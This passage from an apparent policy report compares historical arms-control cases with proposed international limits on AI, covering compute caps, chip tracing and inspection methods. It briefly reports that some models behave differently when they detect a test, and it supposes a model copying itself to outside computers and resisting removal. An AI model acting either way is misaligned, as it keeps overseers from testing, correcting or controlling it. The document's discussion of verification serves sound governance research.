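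This record cannot support a statistical claim. Even if the two most worried of the five powers were also the two most willing to sign, that match would occur by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two states from five. Ranking the states by worry would also be a matter of judgment, and the ranking would change with the danger being considered.

Adding more texts to the comparison would not help much, because the same few governments decide on all of them and their votes on one year's resolution largely repeat their votes on the last. Most of the texts are also non-binding, so signing one commits a government to little, and a government may refuse over a single phrase or the choice of forum. The American votes of 2024 and 2025 on similar military AI texts are more informative than the whole table of signatures, because little else changed between them.

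## When has fear of a technology led rival states to limit it?

Fear has helped persuade rival states to limit a technology, but mostly when they could keep what they valued most. The atomic bomb frightened much of the world in 1945, but the main attempt to control it failed by the end of 1946. Later agreements covered nuclear tests that states could move underground, weapons that some armies thought they could do without, and chemicals that industry could replace.

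| Case | Who was afraid, and of what | Was the fear shared? | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | American scientists, the public and some officials, of atomic war | Apparently not by Stalin | Only one side had the bomb |
| Hotline and test ban (1963) | Both leaders, of nuclear war; the public, of fallout | Yes | Each side could detect open-air tests from a distance |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Western governments, of cheap weapons spreading to weaker states | Only partly | The United States had already given these weapons up |
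| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Scientists and a growing number of governments, of skin cancer and damaged crops | Increasingly | Industry expected to find substitutes |

### The Baruch Plan

Scientists were among the first to fear the atomic bomb. In 1944, before anyone had tested one, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt that an arms race would follow the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such warnings became American policy. In March 1946, a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a UN authority own the raw materials for atomic energy and run every dangerous plant. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

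President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the UN. Baruch warned in June that failure would have "damned every man to be the slave of fear" (quoted in Williams 2005). But he made the consultants' plan harsher. He removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment and demanded a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining assets were its secrecy about its research and its uranium, and that Washington wanted it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

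Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, and each would punish its own violators. Each side's plan required the other to take the first large risk. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, so they went no further.

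Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he appeared to fear neither the bomb's destructive effects nor an arms race. In public, however, he appeared to support inspection. He told an American journalist in October 1946 that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a Soviet proposal for inspection bodies. A Soviet scientist had recently advised the government that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification.

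Many American officials were also less afraid than Baruch's speech suggested. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. Officials who expected a long monopoly worried more about giving it up than about an arms race. They also thought Soviet troops threatened Europe while American forces were going home, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Truman had lost interest in the plan by mid-1946.

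Fear of the bomb also led some people to favour force or threats over agreement. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. A government that fears a technology may try to keep it from its rival instead of agreeing to limit it.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. They suggest that very different circumstances might have, such as equal military power and leaders who were "radically more concerned" about an arms race. So fear could perhaps have saved the plan, but only if leaders in both Moscow and Washington had felt far more of it.

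### From Cuba to the test ban

In October 1962 the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This time both leaders were clearly afraid. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) welcomed steps to keep their ships apart and avoid "irreparable and fatal consequences". They had also learned that messages between them could take many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a teletype hotline. Like the AI incident channel of 2026, it let the two sides warn each other but did not limit what either built.

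The nuclear test ban was a true limit, and work on it began long before the Cuban missile crisis. In *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, Kimball and Boese describe growing public alarm in the 1950s about radioactive fallout from tests. President Eisenhower, who also worried about the cost of the arms race, endorsed a ban in 1957. From late 1958, the Americans, British and Soviets stopped full-scale tests for nearly three years, but they could not agree on inspections.

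Their dispute was about underground tests. An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, while an underground explosion may show up only as a tremor. Kennedy wrote in October 1962, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that scientists agreed instruments would sometimes leave doubt about the cause of a tremor. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' memories, an American diplomat recalled that Washington would not accept any plan without such visits.

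After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections to verify a nuclear test ban. The Americans wanted more, and in July 1963 he withdrew the offer because he thought inspectors would spy. The negotiators left underground tests out of the ban and finished the treaty in ten days.

Before the crisis, the Soviet government had rejected a very similar deal, which Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed in September 1961. It would have banned atmospheric tests without requiring inspections. The Soviet change of position by 1963 is some of the best evidence that shared fear can lead rivals to agree on a limit. But the state of testing had changed too. The Soviet Union had only just resumed atmospheric tests when the 1961 offer was made. The nuclear powers then carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, so by mid-1963 both sides had less to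 lose from a halt.

The superpowers also shared an interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Kennedy hoped the treaty would slow their spread, and neither France nor China signed it. In *What History Can Teach*, the historian James Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both thought such challenges could make war between them more likely. If so, they could agree partly because they feared new nuclear powers as well as each other.

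The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese add that ending the most visible tests weakened public pressure for a full ban, which governments did not complete until 1996. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the Baruch Plan to superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The test ban supports that view, but it also suggests that a partial limit can remove the alarm that might have led to a stronger one.

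### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty against them. His advisers doubted the weapons would be reliable in war, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. They also worried that cheap biological weapons could help weaker states threaten stronger ones. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

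The Soviet Union then expanded its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A defector revealed much of the programme in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The Soviet leaders who signed the ban therefore did not fear the weapons enough to give them up, although some of their officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

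The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The case partly supports this, since the United States publicly questioned Moscow about Sverdlovsk in 1980 but stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention. However, the United States had given up biological weapons for its own reasons, so it had little to gain by leaving. An unverified ban is much riskier for a government that would have liked to keep the weapon.

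### Fear and cost in the ozone talks

CFCs are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They later strengthened the agreement to phase these gases out.

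The political scientists Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, asked why some governments wanted strict rules and others resisted them. They classified countries by how vulnerable each was to damage from pollution and how much it would cost to reduce that pollution. They tested the scheme on the talks to protect the ozone layer and on a European agreement about air pollution.

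| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of cutting pollution | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost of cutting pollution | Dragger | Intermediate |

The scheme fitted several countries' positions in the ozone talks but fitted two important ones poorly. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. One likely reason is that costs changed during the talks. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits, and companies were working on substitutes. Such changes in cost can turn a dragger into a supporter even if its fear has not grown.

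The test separates the reason for fear from the cost of acting on it, but it does not measure fear itself. One government could be much more alarmed than another that is equally exposed. The test is still useful for looking at AI. Norway and Finland, which led the September 2026 call for mandatory tests, resemble pushers because they have no leading developer. The United States is probably an intermediate, because it is exposed to AI accidents and a cap would cost it the most.

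The Montreal Protocol is also the weakest of the four cases as evidence about rival states. CFCs gave no country a military advantage, so a government had little to fear from a rival that cheated. Members could also restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive.

### How experts carry a danger into government

Few ministers could have worked out without expert help that a gas in refrigerators might cause skin cancer. Haas (1992) describes how networks of experts with shared beliefs about a problem, which he calls "epistemic communities", show governments what causes what, help them identify their own interests and suggest terms that negotiators can use.

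*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Since the superpowers had never fought a nuclear war, their leaders had to rely on theories and models to imagine one and work out how to prevent it. An American network of scientists and strategists supplied many of these theories and models. Politicians adopted some of the network's ideas, which then spread to other governments and helped create a shared understanding of arms control. The network was made up of several factions, but they agreed on enough to work together against common rivals.

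The test-ban talks fit this account quite well. In 1958 experts from both sides met for two months and concluded that a network of monitoring stations, with inspections if needed, could verify a full ban. Eisenhower then announced he was ready to negotiate. The Soviet Union had already said it would stop testing if others did, so the experts were not the only influence on him.

Experts had much less success in 1946. Truman let Baruch shape policy, and Baruch chose friends who knew little about atomic matters as his advisers. Soviet scientists could advise Stalin but could hardly campaign against him. Adler and Haas (1992), translated into Spanish as *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, accept that cooperation may depend on whether states use their power to support the practices that experts propose. A later study, *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, looks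 at a similar network behind American and Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s, many of which eventually faltered.

It is also hard to tell whether experts persuade a government or the government promotes experts who already agree with it. Xi's letter praising the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned about losing control of AI, could reflect either.

### When inspection reveals too much

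Even if experts convince two governments that a limit would benefit both, the governments may find no safe way to check that both are complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arms races are expensive, so rivals could usually gain by agreeing to arm less. A state can prove that it isn't secretly cheating by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help a rival attack them or win an arms race.

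In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. The two can agree without inspections if satellites and spies already make detection likely enough to deter cheating. Otherwise, they can agree only if inspections can make detection that likely without exceeding the level of monitoring that the inspected state can safely allow.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *t* is 80%, satellites would catch 40% of violations, and the inspected state can tolerate inspections that catch up to 60%. No deal will work, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

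The threshold *t* is higher if a cheater could arm quickly or gain a lot. It is harder to reach if the work resembles civilian industry, because monitors detect fewer violations. The ceiling *s* is lower if the weapons are kept alongside other secrets. In this model, a more damaging conflict makes a deal easier, because the cheater has more to lose and the inspecting side is less tempted to exploit what it learns. Fear of a terrible arms race can therefore help, but it may not help enough if inspections expose too much.

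Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit air forces, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes, because Saddam Hussein feared that the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him.

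The test ban and the biological weapons ban also fit this pattern. According to a 1963 American government paper cited by Coe and Vaynman, Moscow mainly feared that inspectors would learn where to aim missiles. In 1991, after learning of the Soviet biological programme, the United States passed up a chance to strengthen inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman quote, it did so mainly to protect its own biological defence work.

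Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on inspections for medium-range missiles. By 1987 American officials had proposed a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of others, and the two governments signed a treaty. However, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, had come to power in between.

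A more general difficulty with the argument is that nobody can measure *t* and *s* directly. Researchers therefore rely heavily on what officials said, and a government that wants no limit can always call inspectors spies. Coe and Vaynman themselves note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, expecting the Soviets to refuse. Stalin probably wanted the bomb whatever inspectors might have seen, although his resistance to them looks like a concern about spying. Because of this difficulty, Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, starts by asking why adversaries decide to negotiate at all.

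### Is AI too different?

Private companies build most advanced AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. This difference may matter less than it seems, because private companies also made CFCs and governments still limited them. Coe and Vaynman even expect inspections to be safer when the sites belong to civilian firms with no role in security. But that advantage shrinks as armies and spy agencies come to depend on the same models and data centres.

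AI's civilian value is a bigger obstacle. In 1946 people hoped that atomic energy would bring cheap electricity and new medicines, but they had not yet built an economy around it. More than a billion people already use AI. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers between the wars could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military, but the loss to their economies might have been too great. A cap on all large AI models would also make cheating easier to spot, but it would have a similar drawback. The economic loss would be much smaller if safer systems could provide most of the same benefits, as substitutes did for CFCs.

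It is also unclear where a limit on AI should begin. A nuclear test is a distinct event, but AI improves gradually, and researchers disagree about when a model becomes too dangerous to build. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons bring little strategic benefit once a state can reliably retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful.

AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that its accident risks could seem subtle or fantastic, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made one such risk concrete. The older cases suggest that a disaster is neither enough for an agreement nor always necessary. Hiroshima did not lead to international control, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol because of scientific warnings and measurements. Four cases cannot prove a rule, though, especially since each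 is well known because governments negotiated something. The list omits technologies that frightened people but led to no negotiations.

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that early nuclear policy was also deeply uncertain. In 1944 two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought other countries could catch up within four years, far sooner than Groves later expected. The American army, navy and air force disagreed about what the bomb was for. The consultants who wrote the March 1946 plan relied on treating nuclear fuel to make it unusable in weapons, which is not technically possible. They still produced a detailed plan within a few months, so uncertainty about AI does not by itself make planning premature.

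But uncertainty also did harm by letting officials rely on the forecast that suited them, and secrecy made the forecasts hard to challenge. Groves based his confidence partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss. Officials today could make the same mistake, because they must often judge AI from tests that companies and intelligence agencies keep private.

In one respect, AI may be easier to limit than the bomb was in 1946. Only the United States had the bomb then, so every timetable for controlling it favoured either the Americans or the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think a balanced bargain would have been easier to find if the two countries had had equal military power. The United States and China both build advanced AI, and although the American models are stronger, a limit could bind both countries from the first day.

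## Which limits would match the dangers that rival governments all acknowledge?

The American, Chinese, Russian and European governments all name AI-assisted cyberattacks as a danger, and most also name AI help with biological weapons. These governments would give up the least by keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and away from makers of biological weapons. Restricting self-improving AI or capping training would do much more to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But Trump dismisses that danger, and inspectors could not yet reliably find a small hidden data centre.

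### Where the official warnings overlap

| Danger | Washington | Beijing | Moscow | Britain, France and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI help in making biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Less clearly | Yes |
| AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| People losing control of AI | Under Biden, but Trump dismisses it | Yes, in growing detail | In passing | Yes |
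| Dependence on foreign technology | No, it fears losing its lead | Yes | Yes, above all | In part |

Rival governments all acknowledge the danger of cyberattacks, but they are unlikely to ban AI that can hack. Defenders use the same ability to find and repair flaws, and intelligence agencies want it too. Governments could still test models for it.

American concern about loss of control seems to have peaked under Biden, while Chinese concern has kept growing since.

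### What could rivals safely discuss?

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers sorted 430 quotations by risk and by method of governance, then rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

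Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between the two countries on two risks, unreliable systems and users not knowing how a system works. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias and several other risks, and weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less about remedies. Both wanted to use AI to improve safety and to consult a wide range of people, but overlap on testing, outside audits and licensing was only moderate. The researchers recommended that the two governments discuss tests for abilities that matter to national security and ways to keep advanced models away from non-state groups.

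The strongest agreement was therefore about ordinary product safety, where neither country gains much from the other's failures. The results are also dated, because many of the American quotations came from Biden's order, which Trump revoked, and the Chinese documents predate all three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework. A repeat of the study today might find less overlap on loss of control, with China more worried than the United States.

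*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by leading technical and policy experts. Experts in both the US and China worried about AI escaping human control, but this doesn't show that their governments agree.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks of cooperating. Working together could advance AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. Of the four areas of work the researchers judged against these risks, verification research and writing shared protocols seemed easier than building shared infrastructure or evaluating models together.

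Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Evaluations can reveal more, since a tester has to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so can also improve a rival's models. American and Chinese officials would risk little by comparing testing procedures in their new dialogue, as Bessent expects them to do. Exchanging the actual tests they use to measure models' hacking ability would be much more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues also suggested agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident, which the new warning channel still lacks.

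These are informed judgements, not measurements. The researchers did not compare the benefits of working in each area, and a topic may be safe for rivals to discuss because little depends on it.

### Human control of nuclear use

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima, but Russia has not joined them.

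Most nuclear powers would give up very little by agreeing to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, because their leaders want to make it themselves. Russia might give up more, since it inherited a partly automated Soviet system for ordering a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership.

Inspectors could hardly check compliance, because they would have to examine the software that carries launch orders, and what they learned could help a rival block those orders. But a government that secretly broke the rule would gain little and endanger itself, so governments may keep the promise without inspection. They could still explain their procedures to each other. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.

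### No AI help for makers of biological weapons

All five powers belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, so they have already promised not to make biological weapons. A matching limit on AI would forbid developers to release a model that gives substantial help to someone trying to make one. At the Security Council in September 2026, Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop such weapons, and Trump has offered to use AI to help enforce the convention. Chinese officials have called for joint action against terrorists' misuse of AI.

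China might have to give up more than the United States. The best open models are Chinese, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. A strict rule could therefore stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, while an American company could still sell a similar one through an online service with safeguards. Biologists in every country would lose some help with legitimate work.

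Compliance is unusually easy to check because a government can test a rival's released model without sending inspectors. It can download an open model or buy access to a closed one. The tests are sensitive, since a list of the questions that matter most to a weapon maker is itself dangerous, so each government could keep its questions secret and report only whether a model passed.

Rival governments would first have to agree on what counts as failing a safety test. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American officials considered how much a model adds to what someone could already learn from the internet. A Chinese government institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to name a poison but helps a weapon maker solve laboratory problems might pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

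Testing released models would not reveal whether a government was using a private model in a secret weapons programme. So this limit would protect states mainly from terrorists and criminals, and much less from each other.

### Shared tests before release

Twenty states and the European Commission called for mandatory testing in September 2026, and the Commission can already restrict the sale of a frontier model in the EU. The American government tests models only if developers agree. Russia wants to set its own standards.

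Shared tests would cost a developer some time and secrecy, and the leading country would probably lose most from a delay.

Inspectors would need to know that the model on sale is the one they tested. They could record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about how the model works. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, as China's framework now warns, and that problem is harder to solve. Tests before release also miss models that a company uses only internally, which may include its most capable ones.

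### Restrictions on AI that improves itself

No major government has endorsed a limit on AI that builds better AI. Representative Casar wants Congress to ban such AI, and both the Chinese framework and the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute warn about what it could lead to. Leading developers would give up a great deal under a ban, because AI already writes much of their code and does a growing share of their research.

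This limit is narrower than a general cap on training but probably harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible verification methods. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind two well-known models with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

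But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. It would also need skilled researchers, who are scarce. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of them matter, few enough that inspectors could interview many and rewards could persuade some to report violations. Automating research would weaken this method, because a government could easily copy AI systems that do research and hide the copies.

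Inspectors could also work full-time at the laboratories, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Reading a developer's code would reveal the developer's most valuable ideas to a rival. Scher suggests having an AI system read the code and report only possible violations, but each side would need to trust that system. He guesses that a legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

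### A cap on the largest training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained an early draft of a cap, but no major government has endorsed one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, is the most detailed recent version. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

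Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs starting at about a twentieth of the computation estimated for GPT-4, a 2023 model, though people could keep using existing models. They admit that the United States would give up its lead and that everyone would forgo some useful AI. China would also give up its chance to catch up. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight, four of which set firm limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

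### How would inspectors check a cap?

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the special memory they need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it could link 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. A full count would also reveal a country's computing power to its rivals, and a register of data centres would give them locations to target with missiles.

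The next task is to find undeclared data centres. A site with about 10,000 H100s uses some 10 megawatts, and satellites can spot its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can look like a hospital or a hotel from above, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one trial, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that even a site with 100,000 chips could go undetected if a government actively hides it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide data centres under the sea.

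Whether a hidden site matters depends on the cap. The times below assume that an H100 performs 10^15 calculations a second at full speed and that training runs at 40% of that speed.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 80 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP could therefore work fairly well even if inspectors found only the large sites, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require them to find clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container. This is why the MIRI draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

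The looser cap is easier to check but permits more dangerous models, and it would weaken with time. Scher and colleagues say better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10^26 could produce a model that would take about 80 times as much computing today. This is the main reason they want to restrict research.

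At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras and meters on the power supply and network to tell whether chips are training a new model or serving users, but they would also learn about the site's equipment and security. If they were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off. A complete shutdown is the easiest limit to verify, because inspectors can confirm that a building is using no power without learning anything about the AI inside it. It is also the most disruptive, because the same chips serve people who use AI every day.

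Training records would provide a further check. A developer would save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. They would need the developer's data and code, which it wants to hide from a rival. The two sides could run the check on a sealed computer, but both would have to trust its chips.

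*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way around this by recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, though the method does not cover undeclared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that treaty proposals depend on tools that governments cannot yet rely on, including meters built into chips and mathematical proofs that a training run followed the rules. Inspectors today could count chips and watch large buildings, but they could not confirm what a rival is training without seeing its secrets.

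### Would governments accept strong limits if they understood the danger?

Scher and colleagues believe that enough concern about advanced AI would make governments willing to agree on limits. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the risk. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough, since governments take strict measures against far less likely disasters.

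Sceptics reply that a government that understood the danger might still refuse to stop, because its rival could cheat and win. Vance answered similarly when a journalist asked him about a pause. Coe and Vaynman argue in their work on arms control that the inspections needed to prevent cheating may themselves be too dangerous to accept.

The two sides disagree partly about what a lead is worth. MIRI's researchers think a superintelligence built with current methods would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, so winning the race is worth nothing. Many sceptics think the winner would have a good chance of controlling it. In the two-state model, a government facing a 10% risk from racing alone will stop alongside its rival only if a catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as the lead is good. Most people would say extinction easily meets this test, but a leader who considers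 domination by a rival almost as bad as extinction might disagree.

They also disagree about whether the same evidence would convince leaders in both capitals. The incidents of 2026 alarmed some of Trump's officials but not Trump. Advocates can fairly reply that a break-in at a software company is weak evidence of extinction risk, but leaders may never get stronger evidence short of a catastrophe.

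Finally, they disagree about whether a government would discover cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause and watch each other for secret progress. The pause can hold without trust if each country gains more from the agreement than it spends on the monitoring needed to deter cheating. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can advance and the less time its rival has to react.

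In Gan's example, a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years into it. The agreement can hold for about 19 months. If each country also does safety research that the other can verify, it can last about 25 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, nearly 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot hold even at the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, and MIRI wants one that could last decades.

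These figures depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain and lose. Gan also leaves out what countries would lose by exposing secrets to inspectors, so the true limit could be shorter. But much of the pressure comes from the growing supply of chips, and the MIRI draft would cap chip production. A long pause is therefore more plausible if it covers chip factories as well as AI laboratories.

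Gan also finds that agreements are harder to keep when the countries are more alike. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal rivals may find it easier to agree on fair terms, but they would have less warning if one cheated.

### Conditional commitments

Governments that cannot agree on a cap today could promise to accept one under stated conditions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions one such proposal, a conditional AI safety treaty whose parties would check each other's compliance.

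A government could agree to limit training on the condition that its rival does the same. The American and Chinese governments could each pass a law that caps training only after the other's law takes effect and inspectors are in place. A government that made this offer would lose nothing if its rival refused, and would no longer have to fear stopping alone.

Governments could also agree to a pause that takes effect only if the danger appears, for example if tests show that a leading model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. They would not have to agree beforehand on how likely this is. Suppose, with invented figures, that each country would lose 10 units from a pause. A government that saw a 5% chance of needing one would expect to lose only 0.5 units by signing, while a government that saw a 60% chance would expect to get the pause it wanted.

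Scher and colleagues object to waiting until a model is dangerous before imposing limits, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Once a developer has trained such a model, inspectors must control its use as well as the training of new ones. A government that was ahead when a model tested as dangerous would also be tempted to argue that the test was faulty. The condition that triggers limits would have to be set well short of disaster, and an independent body would have to judge whether a model had met it.

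Governments could not rely on either kind of promise if they waited until then to work out how to check it. They could register chips and develop inspection methods together now, without slowing anyone's AI. Even a government that doubts it will ever need a cap would lose little by doing this, and Bucknall and colleagues rate research on verification among the safer things for rivals to do together. A rival might hide a flaw in jointly built tools to fake compliance later, so the researchers suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.
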